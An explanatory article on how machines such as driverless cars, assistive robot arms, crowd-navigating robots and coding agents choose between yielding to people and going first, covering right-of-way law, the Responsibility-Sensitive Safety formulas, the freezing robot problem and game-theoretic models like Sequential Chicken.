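# When an AI agent should yield to a human and when it should lead

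## What it means for a machine to yield or to lead

A machine that works among people often reaches a point where it and a person cannot both go first. To yield is to let the person act, pass or decide first, even though this slows the machine's own progress. To lead is to act, pass or decide first and rely on the person to adjust. Stopping to ask the person what to do is also yielding, because the machine waits while the person decides. The choice comes up for driverless cars, for robot arms that help disabled people eat and drink, and for programs that write code or handle purchases. Engineers in these fields have mostly worked on it separately, using different terms.

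### Space, control and decisions

When a driverless car and a pedestrian are heading for the same few metres of road, they are in what *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) calls a space-sharing conflict. This means that an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same place at the same time in the near future. They need not be on a collision course yet, and they need not both be aware of the conflict. The pedestrian may be looking at a phone and not have noticed the car. Researchers who test driving software need a definition a computer can check, so *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) counts a conflict only when two vehicles approach the same spot within a set time of each other. Under either definition, one road user passes first, they collide, or both stop and neither gets through.

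In shared autonomy, a person and a program both steer the same machine, an arrangement that *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes as control authority distributed between the two. For example, someone who cannot use their own hands pushes a joystick to move a robot arm's gripper toward a cup, while software computes its own path from camera images. This conflict is over control, and it allows compromises that a conflict over the road does not. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) surveys schemes that take a weighted average of the two commands, schemes that pass control of the whole machine back and forth, and schemes that split the job, so that the person positions the gripper while the program turns it and sets its grip. A program can therefore yield in part, or yield on one thing and lead on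 another. When the arrangement fails, the machine usually makes a movement that neither the person nor the program commanded.

A software agent must also choose whether to yield or lead, even though it can't physically get in anyone's way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that one person is running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is programming a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped to wait for that person, though either could have picked an answer and carried on.

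Here the conflict is over a decision, and an agent can keep working while it yields. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with an unanswered question can search old records for the answer or work on the parts of the task that do not depend on it. A car yielding to a pedestrian has nothing comparable to do. Many users also write down in advance when they want an agent to stop. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found instructions telling coding agents to pause and defer when a request is ambiguous, an action is high-stakes, or something in the environment blocks the work.

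An agent takes the initiative when it starts the next step of a shared task without waiting for an instruction. This is different from leading, because an agent that proposes a step and then waits for approval has taken the initiative and still yielded. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) classifies agents by the user's role. An "operator" does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A "consultant" watches the agent plan and work over long stretches, and an "approver" has to step in only when the agent has a problem it cannot solve alone. Many systems still take no initiative. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) found that most agents in programs that help people explore data through charts became active only when something outside triggered them.

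### Reasons to give way

Suppose a phone call drops. If both people ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they never finish the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses this case to illustrate a coordination problem, in which people can all gain by coordinating their actions and have more than one way to do it. The person who rings back pays for the call and gets a payoff of 1, the one who waits gets 2, and both get 0 if they do the same thing. Neither knows more than the other or has a better claim. One of them has to ring back, and almost any rule for choosing who does will work as long as both follow it. Many traffic rules are similar. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives priority to the driver on the right when two drivers reach an unsigned junction at the same moment, although that driver has no better claim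 to go first.

A rule of this sort creates right of way, the entitlement by law or custom to use a contested space first. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 525* (2024) defines it as "the privilege of the immediate use of the highway". Drivers don't have to use this privilege, and the California DMV tells them to give it up when that will help prevent a collision. In Britain, the rules in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* never give anyone right of way and only advise drivers when to give it to others.

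The legal duty to give way is also narrower than yielding in the everyday sense. Under the international *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who must give way to other vehicles may not go on if doing so might force their drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. A driver who goes through a wide gap ahead of another car has therefore met the duty, despite going first.

Besides coordination, there are two reasons to yield, knowledge and authority, which philosophers have long distinguished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls someone whose word gives others a reason to believe something, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, a theoretical authority. A practical authority issues directives, which give others a reason to act. The distinction also applies to machines, though the philosophers mostly had states and citizens in mind. An agent that asks which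 time zone the company uses is yielding to knowledge, and its reason to yield lapses once it has good evidence that the person is mistaken. Such evidence does not so easily remove the reason to follow a legitimate directive, which most theorists think comes from who issued it, whatever its content.

The robot arm shows how the reasons can favour different sides. A woman steers the gripper toward the cup on the left. The program's camera shows that the left cup is empty and the right one full, and the program has already carried the hand most of the way to the right. Knowledge of the cups favours the program. Coordination requires only that one side give in soon, and it also favours the program because the hand is closer to the right cup. But the drink is hers, and so is the choice of cup. Perhaps she wants the empty one to have it refilled. Authority favours letting her turn the hand around,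 and a designer who considered only accuracy and speed would have built an arm that overrules her.

Authority has limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a workplace manager's order can displace an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, without displacing the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the woman's authority over which cup to drink from may not extend to a cup of bleach.

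A software agent, by contrast, may have permission to do far more than anyone has asked of it. For example, it may be able to delete files that no one has told it to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what its user requested.

Agents stop for several reasons. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sampled half a million completed turns by its coding agent, Claude Code, and had Claude classify the reasons for its stops. The paper reports that 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. An agent that stops for test results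 or to clarify a request lacks knowledge, while one that stops for approval lacks authority. Offering a choice could fit either description, since the user may know which approach will work or may simply be entitled to pick one.

### The arithmetic of going first

The simplest way to choose between yielding and leading is to compare what each is likely to cost. Suppose a car can wait for a pedestrian or go. Waiting costs a delay, D. Going costs nothing if the pedestrian waits, and a collision, C, if the pedestrian steps out. Write p for the chance that the pedestrian yields. Going then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and it beats waiting only when that is smaller than D, which is to say when

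p > 1 − D/C.

If yielding causes a delay of 4 seconds and a collision is valued as a loss of 10,000 seconds, the machine should go first only when p, the probability that the pedestrian gives way, exceeds 0.9996. This allows less than one failure to give way in every 2,500 encounters, so someone who waits 999 times in 1,000 is not reliable enough. Doubling the delay to 8 seconds lowers the threshold only to 0.9992.

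Ten thousand seconds is less than three hours, which is too low a figure for the harm of hitting somebody. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) rates a crash as millions of times worse than losing a second of commuting time. At one million seconds, the threshold rises to 0.999996, or one failure in 250,000. The same calculation gives a much lower threshold for a coding agent. If a reply takes 20 minutes and a wrong guess takes two hours to fix, the agent should guess whenever it has better than a five-in-six chance of being correct. This difference in thresholds is a large part of why a car should brake in situations where a coding agent might reasonably proceed.

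The calculation simplifies by allowing the car only one decision, with no chance to brake late, and by assuming that waiting is always safe. Camara and colleagues point out that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two pushy ones, because each keeps trying to let the other through while the distance between them shrinks.

A more serious fault is that the sum treats p as fixed, when it depends on what the car does, both in this encounter and in all earlier ones. Camara and colleagues cite a trial in which an automated minibus ran for several weeks on commuter routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The trial suggested that once local people had learned the bus would stop for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, sometimes just for fun. Each wait gives people another reason to step out, so p falls and the vehicle waits more often.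 The delay also grows, because a second pedestrian may be following the first. A car that strictly followed the threshold could end up yielding every time and never getting through.

The driver's behaviour also affects the pedestrian's. Human drivers sometimes head straight for a pedestrian, or even speed up, to make the person step back onto the pavement, which raises p. Markkula and colleagues note that a driver may also avoid looking at a pedestrian to make clear that the car will not stop. They use the word "interaction" only for cases where the conflict influences the behaviour of both parties. A calculation that treats the pedestrian's behaviour as fixed leaves out much of what happens at a crossing.

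People who work with software agents change their habits too. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of the rise in running without approval may come from people changing a default setting they disliked. Still, when an agent weighs whether someone will catch its mistake, its own record has probably influenced how closely that person is watching.

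### Five views

Researchers and designers have taken five main positions on how a machine should choose between yielding and leading. The first is that it should follow rules in every encounter that its designers set in advance, much as drivers follow traffic law. The second is that machine and person should negotiate on the spot, as when a car and a pedestrian settle right-of-way by showing their intentions through speed and position and watching each other's movements. The third, common in robotics, gives control at each moment to whichever side is more reliable at that point in the task. In some of the systems that Farhadi and colleagues survey, the program's share of control grows with its confidence about what the user intends. The fourth lets the person choose who leads. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), for example, users of a robot arm set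 the program's share of control with a dial. The fifth is that a machine uncertain about what people want should defer to them, because their orders and objections are evidence of what they want.

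## The view that machines should give way by fixed rule

On the first of the five views, designers should decide who goes first before the machine meets anyone. Some early corridor robots worked this way. In *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt programmed a wheeled robot called Minnie to make way for people in a hallway. When someone approached, Minnie moved to its right to show that it had detected them, stayed there while they passed, and then returned to its course. If the corridor was too narrow for a comfortable gap, it moved over as far as it safely could.

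Ten volunteers each walked past the robot Minnie six times, with a gap of 20, 30 or 40 centimetres. They found the widest gap most comfortable, rating it 4.25 out of 5 on average, though one felt that the robot "was paying too much attention to him". At the narrower gaps Minnie sometimes hardly needed to turn, and a few people thought it had ignored them. All three gaps got higher ratings the second time. Pacchierotti and colleagues put this down partly to the robot's consistency, since it always started from the same spot and turned the same way. Ten people from one university are too few to confirm this explanation, but the result fits the most common argument for fixed rules, that people can learn them.

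### The case for deciding in advance

Being predictable matters more on a road, where a misunderstanding can kill. If every driverless car stops for anyone on a zebra crossing, a pedestrian can cross without working out whether a particular car will stop. Blind pedestrians gain the most, because they cannot see whether a car is slowing down.

A fixed rule can also protect the person more likely to be hurt in a collision. A car that negotiated with pedestrians at every crossing could learn to intimidate them, as some human drivers do. Under Britain's Highway Code, since 2022, the road users who can do the most harm have had the greatest responsibility, and drivers turning into a road should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it. Living Streets, a pedestrian charity, supported these changes. They concern human drivers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a delivery vehicle with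 nobody on board.

A rule makes it easier to decide who was at fault after a crash. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, argues that vague liability is a heavy burden on manufacturers, which cannot predict what they will have to pay for. If the rule specifies who had to brake, investigators can check the recorded speeds and distances against it. In California, those records should exist because the state's new regulations for driverless vehicles (California DMV, *Order to Adopt*) require each vehicle to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

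Engineers can also check a written rule before a car goes on sale. The alternative is to judge the car by its driving record, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that nobody could drive far enough to do so. They estimate that human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that would take a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software, because the change might introduce a new fault.

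Much of this argument depends on the thousandfold target, which is the authors' own assumption. For a car only as safe as a human driver, they calculate 30 million miles, and robotaxi fleets have driven several times that. The point about software changes holds for either target.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, turns a driver's legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It starts from five rules:

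1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right-of-way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum following distance, which the authors work out from the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and happens to be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes less sharply than the car in front. The gap must be large enough that the cars have still not touched when both have stopped:

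d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and B is the front car's assumed maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 7.5 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It then needs 32 metres to stop from 16 metres per second, while the front car needs 14.06 metres to stop from 15. The minimum gap is therefore 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres, which the rear car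 covers in 1.7 seconds at its original speed.

The required gap depends heavily on the inputs. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, which Hasuo gives as an example, it shrinks to about 21 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it needs only 15 metres.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car must then start braking at b or harder within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. A car that does this will provably never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or roll backwards. A collision can only follow a dangerous spell, and when one begins, the gap is still just large enough for the required braking to work. The rear car therefore ends the spell either at a safe distance or at a standstill. The same reasoning applies to any later spell.

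At a junction, the car without priority has to keep clear. As it approaches on a side road, it must always be able to stop before the main road, even if it responds slowly. At 10 metres per second, with the same response time and braking, it needs about 20 metres to stop. While it can still stop in time, cars on the main road may drive normally.

Right-of-way doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, one car is stuck in the middle of a junction, facing a red light, and another approaches on green. The approaching car has right-of-way but has room to stop, so it must brake. At 15 metres per second it needs about 40 metres to stop, more than in the earlier example because the stuck car is stationary.

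Suppose instead that the other car pulls out when the approaching car is only 30 metres away. The other car has broken the rule and is responsible for any crash, but the fifth rule still requires the approaching car to do what it can to avoid one. If the approaching car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it can stop in about 22 metres, so RSS requires it to stop.

The model treats pedestrians in the same way, with different numbers. On a residential street they have priority, and a car must stay at least 50 centimetres from someone standing in the road, the distance the person could cover by accelerating for half a second at 2 m/s² and then slowing to a stop at the same rate. Where the car has priority, for example at a crossing with a red light for pedestrians, it may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. It must stop for someone who steps out if it has room to do so. Under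 the model, the car is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out too close, and it may approach the crossing at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

Here, making fault clear conflicts with protecting vulnerable people. Many drivers would slow down for a small child at the kerb even if the light was green. Companies that sell self-driving cars also have an obvious interest in how responsibility is assigned.

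The RSS paper also warns against excessive caution, arguing that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic. It rejects the idea that a careful car should never make anyone else adjust, because such a car would have to wait for a huge gap before every lane change. In the RSS model, a car without priority may enter a junction as long as the car with priority has time to brake. This may go further than the Convention on Road Traffic allows, since a driver who has to brake at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s, stopping in under four seconds, could fairly call that abrupt.

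The amount of caution depends on the values in the formula. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Assuming that a speeding car is hidden behind every building has a similar effect. A robot that prepares for every possible movement may find no safe path and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, so someone has to judge how much risk is reasonable before the rule can be fixed.

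### What the law requires

Regulators have accepted part of this view. Regulations that California approved in April 2026 require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles will obey the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people inside the vehicle or other road users. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation.

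Driverless cars in California therefore have the same duty at crosswalks as human drivers. The Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. It also forbids pedestrians from suddenly stepping into the path of a vehicle that is dangerously close. RSS divides responsibility in roughly the same way, but it also has a formula for safe distances, which the state does not prescribe. The California DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so each manufacturer has to explain which standards it applied.

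California's rules for emergencies are more specific. From July 2026, companies running cars that need no human driver must certify that staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it, so a firefighter doesn't have to rely on the car recognising a hand signal. Officials can also close off an area electronically, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

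Sidewalk delivery robots have a more explicit duty to yield. Florida gives them the rights and duties of pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks, so cars must wait for them at crosswalks. But the robots must yield to actual pedestrians and not interfere with them unreasonably.

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published shortly before the vote, explained that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which were likely to include the European Union and Japan. The technical regulation is a template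 that countries such as the United States and China may choose to adopt.

Both texts require vehicles to obey traffic law and manufacturers to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. Comparing a car with a careful human takes more judgement than checking a distance. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on manufacturers' safety management, their documented case for safety, and monitoring on the road.

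GlobalAutoRegs summarises guidance that the UK has proposed on how to apply the UN texts. One proposal says that a vehicle must have some way to detect and respond to police and other "road safety agents" who tell it to pull over, give way or move out of the way. Their instructions may come by siren, lights, loudspeaker or written sign. Remote staff may deal with the instruction, or the officer may drive the vehicle. Another proposal, on a paragraph about unreasonable disruption of traffic, clarifies that an automated car may still join a motorway from a slip road or wait to turn across traffic, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. Like RSS, these proposals do not require a careful vehicle to yield to everyone all the time.

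### When rules are silent or conflict

If four cars reach an unsigned junction from four directions at the same moment, California's rule of priority for the driver on the right requires each driver to wait for another, so nobody moves. Human drivers resolve the deadlock by waving or edging forward. RSS does not resolve it, because its proof shows only that cars will not collide, which holds even if they never move.

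A blocked lane causes similar trouble. If a van is parked beside a line that cars may not cross and no traffic is coming the other way, a human driver would probably check the road and go round. A driverless car in California may break a traffic law only when safety requires it, and waiting behind the van is safe. The car therefore stays there unless the law has an exception for obstructions or an officer waves it through.

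Sometimes two duties conflict, as when a car is waiting at a red light and an ambulance behind it, with its siren on, can get past only if the car crosses the stop line. Crossing might help the patient but endanger someone on the crosswalk. California's safety exception would allow the car to cross if that made road users safer overall, but the car has to work out whether it would.

Fixed rules also depend on other people behaving in the usual way. Three of the volunteers in Minnie's corridor walked on the left because they imagined they were heading for an office on that side. When Minnie followed its rule and moved to its right to let them pass, it moved to the side they were on, and they gave way to it by crossing back over.

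People can also take advantage of a rule once they know it. Under RSS, anyone who steps out more than 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second can count on the car to stop, even where the car has priority. The minibus trial in France and Greece suggests that some people would do this regularly.

### Ranking and extending the rules

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that most of these gaps call for more rules, or for an order of importance among them. RSS already has such an order. A car may swerve to avoid one crash only if it keeps to the limits that protect everyone else. California has a rule for when the authorities send a driverless truck on a detour that would break a legal limit on height, length or weight. The company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can take the detour. The four cars at the junction need only one more rule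 to break the tie, such as a random draw.

Adding rules carelessly can create new conflicts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their rules so that a car can consider every other vehicle separately. For each vehicle, the rules limit how fast the car may accelerate or specify how hard it must brake, and the car obeys the strictest limit. They show that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

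Hasuo uses logic to set out what a sound addition would need. Each rule pairs a condition that the car can check from current speeds and positions with a response, such as braking to a halt. Someone must prove that a response begun while the condition holds will not end in a collision. In the following-distance rule, the condition is that the gap exceeds d, and the response is to brake at b after no more than ρ seconds. A car will not crash if, at every moment, it either meets the condition of a proven rule or is carrying out a response that it began while that rule's condition held.

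Each proof assumes that other drivers also meet their responsibilities, so a further proof must show that the car meets its own. This adds work, but engineers can add new rules without redoing the old proofs. Some additions let a car drive less cautiously. In one extension Hasuo describes, the car may swerve as well as brake, so it can drive safely with a smaller gap.

Fixed rules are hard to write because they must cover so many situations. Hasuo accepts that a complete set would take an enormous effort, since even the simple case of one car following another needs a careful proof. In 2022 the existing proofs were written by hand, without a computer to check each step, so mistakes were likely in proofs about complicated traffic. The proofs also don't cover errors in the car's measurements, so a car that misjudges the distance to a cyclist can follow the rule exactly and still hit them.

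Hasuo's practical solution is to apply the rules to only part of the driving. A complex controller, possibly a neural network that no one can fully verify, drives as long as at least one of the safety conditions holds. When the last of them is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and carries out the proven response. It hands back control once the condition holds again. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller has to drive as well as it can. These would probably include the blocked lane and the ambulance, so the controller that is hardest to check would handle the cases that most need judgement.

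Hasuo also wants future rules to take account of what drivers intend and know. A car's flashing indicator changes other drivers' duties only if they have noticed it, so a car following such a rule would have to make sure they have noticed.

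## The view that right-of-way should be negotiated through movement

Two people heading for the same doorway seldom need a rule. One speeds up a little or the other hangs back, usually before either has thought about it. Supporters of negotiation want machines to settle right-of-way in the same way. Much of the case for this comes from robots whose planning did not account for people adjusting to them.

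### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk, treats those places as occupied, and looks for a free path to its goal. Once the crowd is dense enough, the robot finds no free path, so it stops or makes a long and possibly dangerous detour, even where a person would have walked straight through.

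Uncertainty seems to be the cause. If the robot's estimate of a walker's velocity could be wrong by 0.3 metres per second in any direction, the walker could be anywhere in a circle 0.6 metres wide after one second and 3 metres wide after five. Three of the larger circles would cover about 20 square metres, which is all the floor space the robot had in Trautman's later experiments.

Many roboticists therefore tried to predict each person's movements more accurately. Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction cannot solve the problem. A robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk must still fit its path into the space they leave free. As more people enter the room, that space shrinks and the best remaining path gets worse without limit. Uncertainty about where people will walk adds to the problem. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder leave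 no gap, though they would part if the robot kept coming. In one run, the robot swung so wide to avoid people that it hit a wall.

People make space for each other all the time, so it is a mistake to assume that they will walk the same paths whatever a robot does. Trautman points out that if people never made space for each other, everyone in a crowded room would try to move along the walls.

A robot could go to the other extreme and assume that everyone will give way to any path it chooses. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. His own program treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path together. It starts with a separate prediction for each walker. It then takes each possible combination of paths and multiplies its probability by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

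1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h reflects how close people normally come to each other, and α sets how strongly they avoid getting closer. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two walkers on the same spot, about 0.4 at a distance of h, and about 0.99 at three times h. This makes near-collisions very unlikely, while paths that bend slightly around each other remain likely. The robot picks the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own, and repeats the calculation with new observations. If someone fails to make room, the observations soon outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

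Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tried this with a robot that had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months they collected 488 runs, some with the robot controlled by one of several programs and others with a person steering it remotely. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision.

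When the robot predicted each person's movement separately, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 28% of 89 runs with the joint model. The figure fell to 19% of 108 runs when the joint model also estimated which food counters people were heading for. The program that predicted people separately had those estimates too, so it performed much worse than the basic joint model despite having more information about each person. A simpler program, which moved straight ahead only when the way was clear, was always safe but made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

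The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it. All the programs also failed in crowds above 0.8 people per square metre, and human remote drivers did better at every density. But the gap between 63% and 28% is large and supports the claim that a robot in a crowd has to rely on some cooperation.

Later researchers changed both the model and the strategy. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, objected that a formula written by hand may not produce humanlike paths. Their program counts the people in each cell of a grid around a walker and learns from recordings of real pedestrians how the walker's velocity depends on those counts. With *Frozone* (2020), a robot instead identifies pedestrians who might box it in and steers away from them early. The pedestrians don't have to do anything,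 but the method works only if the robot has somewhere else to go.

### One round of Chicken

Robots can also freeze because people take advantage of them, as the minibus trial in France and Greece suggested. Similarly, a customer in the cafeteria kept stepping in front of the robot after noticing that it turned on the spot to look for a way out. Better prediction does not solve this, because the robot may correctly predict that nobody will let it through.

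Researchers often analyse this problem with the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a machine and a person are about to cross paths and each must choose once, at the same moment, whether to yield or go. The table shows how many seconds each loses, with the machine's loss first.

| | Person yields | Person goes |
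|---|---|---|
| Machine yields | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Machine goes | 0, 2 | 100, 100 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In two of the equilibria, one side always goes and the other always yields. These are efficient, but two strangers in identical positions have no basis for deciding which of them should go.

In the remaining equilibrium, both choose at random. If the machine goes with probability q, the person expects to lose 100q seconds by going and 2 seconds by yielding. These losses are equal when q is 0.02. The same reasoning applies to the machine, so each side goes 2% of the time. Both go in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of encounters, and both yield in 96%.

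If people know that the machine always yields, their best choice is to go every time, because they lose nothing by going and two seconds by yielding. The machine then loses two seconds at every encounter. If people believed that the machine went even 3% of the time, they would lose three seconds on average by going, so they would do better to yield.

### Sequential Chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can see what the other is doing. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, therefore turned Chicken into a series of games called Sequential Chicken. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach a crossing point, each along a line of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot steer or stop completely, and they can communicate only by letting the other see where they are.

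The state of the game is (y, x, t), where y and x are the numbers of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian still have to travel and t is the turn. Each choice of speeds leads to a new state, which is itself a game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| Vehicle fast | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

The value of the current state, v(y, x, t), is what each side can expect from this table if both play the equilibrium. This definition is recursive, because each entry is the value of another table. But both sides always move forward, so every sequence ends with either a crash or someone getting through. A computer can fill in the values at the end and work backwards.

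A simplified version shows how the strategy changes with distance. If exactly one side slows, that side loses two seconds and the encounter ends. If both slow or both go, they play again one step closer. (This ignores the little time they lose by slowing together.) If they have not settled it after the last turn, they crash and each loses 100 seconds.

Let W be the loss each side expects if this turn settles nothing, and s the chance that each side slows. Slowing costs W if the other side also slows, and 2 if it doesn't. Going costs nothing if the other side slows, and W if it doesn't. The two choices are equally good when

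s = (W − 2) / (2W − 2).

On the last turn W is 100, so s is 98/198, or just under half. That gives each side an expected loss of 50.5 seconds at the start of the last turn, which becomes W for the turn before. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Turns left | Chance that each side slows | Expected loss, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 46% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 49% | 25.8 |
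| 1 | 49% | 50.5 |

Far from the crossing, both sides nearly always keep going, because they still have plenty of time to settle who goes first. As they get closer, each becomes more likely to slow on each turn. The chance of slowing never exceeds one half, because by the end it is as bad for both sides to slow as for both to go. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the same pattern in the full game. Once one side has slowed and the other has not, the contest is over and both move fast for the rest of the encounter.

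Fox and colleagues found that the best strategies must include some chance of a collision. In the simplified game, that chance is about 1% when the encounter starts eight turns before a possible collision. This is much higher than in the single round, where two polite players could both stop. If a crash were as bad as a million-second delay and the players had enough turns, the chance would be about one in a million.

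It is debatable whether this trade-off is worthwhile. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) presents Sequential Chicken as a solution to freezing, since some pedestrians will yield and the vehicle will make progress. In the simplified game, the machine halves its average delay from two seconds to one. But a 1% chance of losing 100 seconds adds an average of one second, so the machine does no better overall than one that always yields. The trade-off looks better on a busy street, where letting one pedestrian through may mean waiting for twenty more.

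In 2026, Soni and Fox tested the model on pedestrians with a slow one-passenger vehicle. They show how to turn the model into a controller. The vehicle extends the pedestrian's current direction in a straight line and finds where it crosses the vehicle's route. If the two would arrive there far enough apart in time, the vehicle carries on. Otherwise it looks up the equilibrium for their current positions and picks fast or slow (half speed) at random, using the equilibrium's probabilities. The vehicle repeats this every half second and keeps no record of earlier moves, so it treats a pedestrian who has been hesitating the same as one who has been striding towards the road.

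### Planning through the other driver's reaction

Car drivers negotiate too, most obviously when they merge. A driver who needs to change lanes in heavy traffic may find no gap long enough, but can often create one by moving over slightly so that the car behind slows down. A program that first predicts what the other cars will do and then plans around them will never find this manoeuvre, because it predicts that the gap will stay closed.

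Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2016. For each trajectory the robot car might take, their program estimates the trajectory that would suit the human driver best in response, and the car chooses the plan that works out best once the driver has responded. The computer searches by making small changes to the plan. If R measures how good the outcome is for the car, u is the car's planned sequence of controls and h is the human's, the effect of a small change in the plan is

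dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂h)(∂h\*/∂u).

The first term measures the direct effect of the change, such as bringing the car closer to its target lane. The second measures the indirect effect through the human's best response, h\*. If moving 10 centimetres to the left would make the driver behind brake, the second term includes the benefit of the extra room.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the human too passive. The method assumes that the driver can foresee the car's trajectory and will adjust to it as if it were fixed. Real drivers cannot foresee another car's plan several seconds ahead, and they may try to change it.

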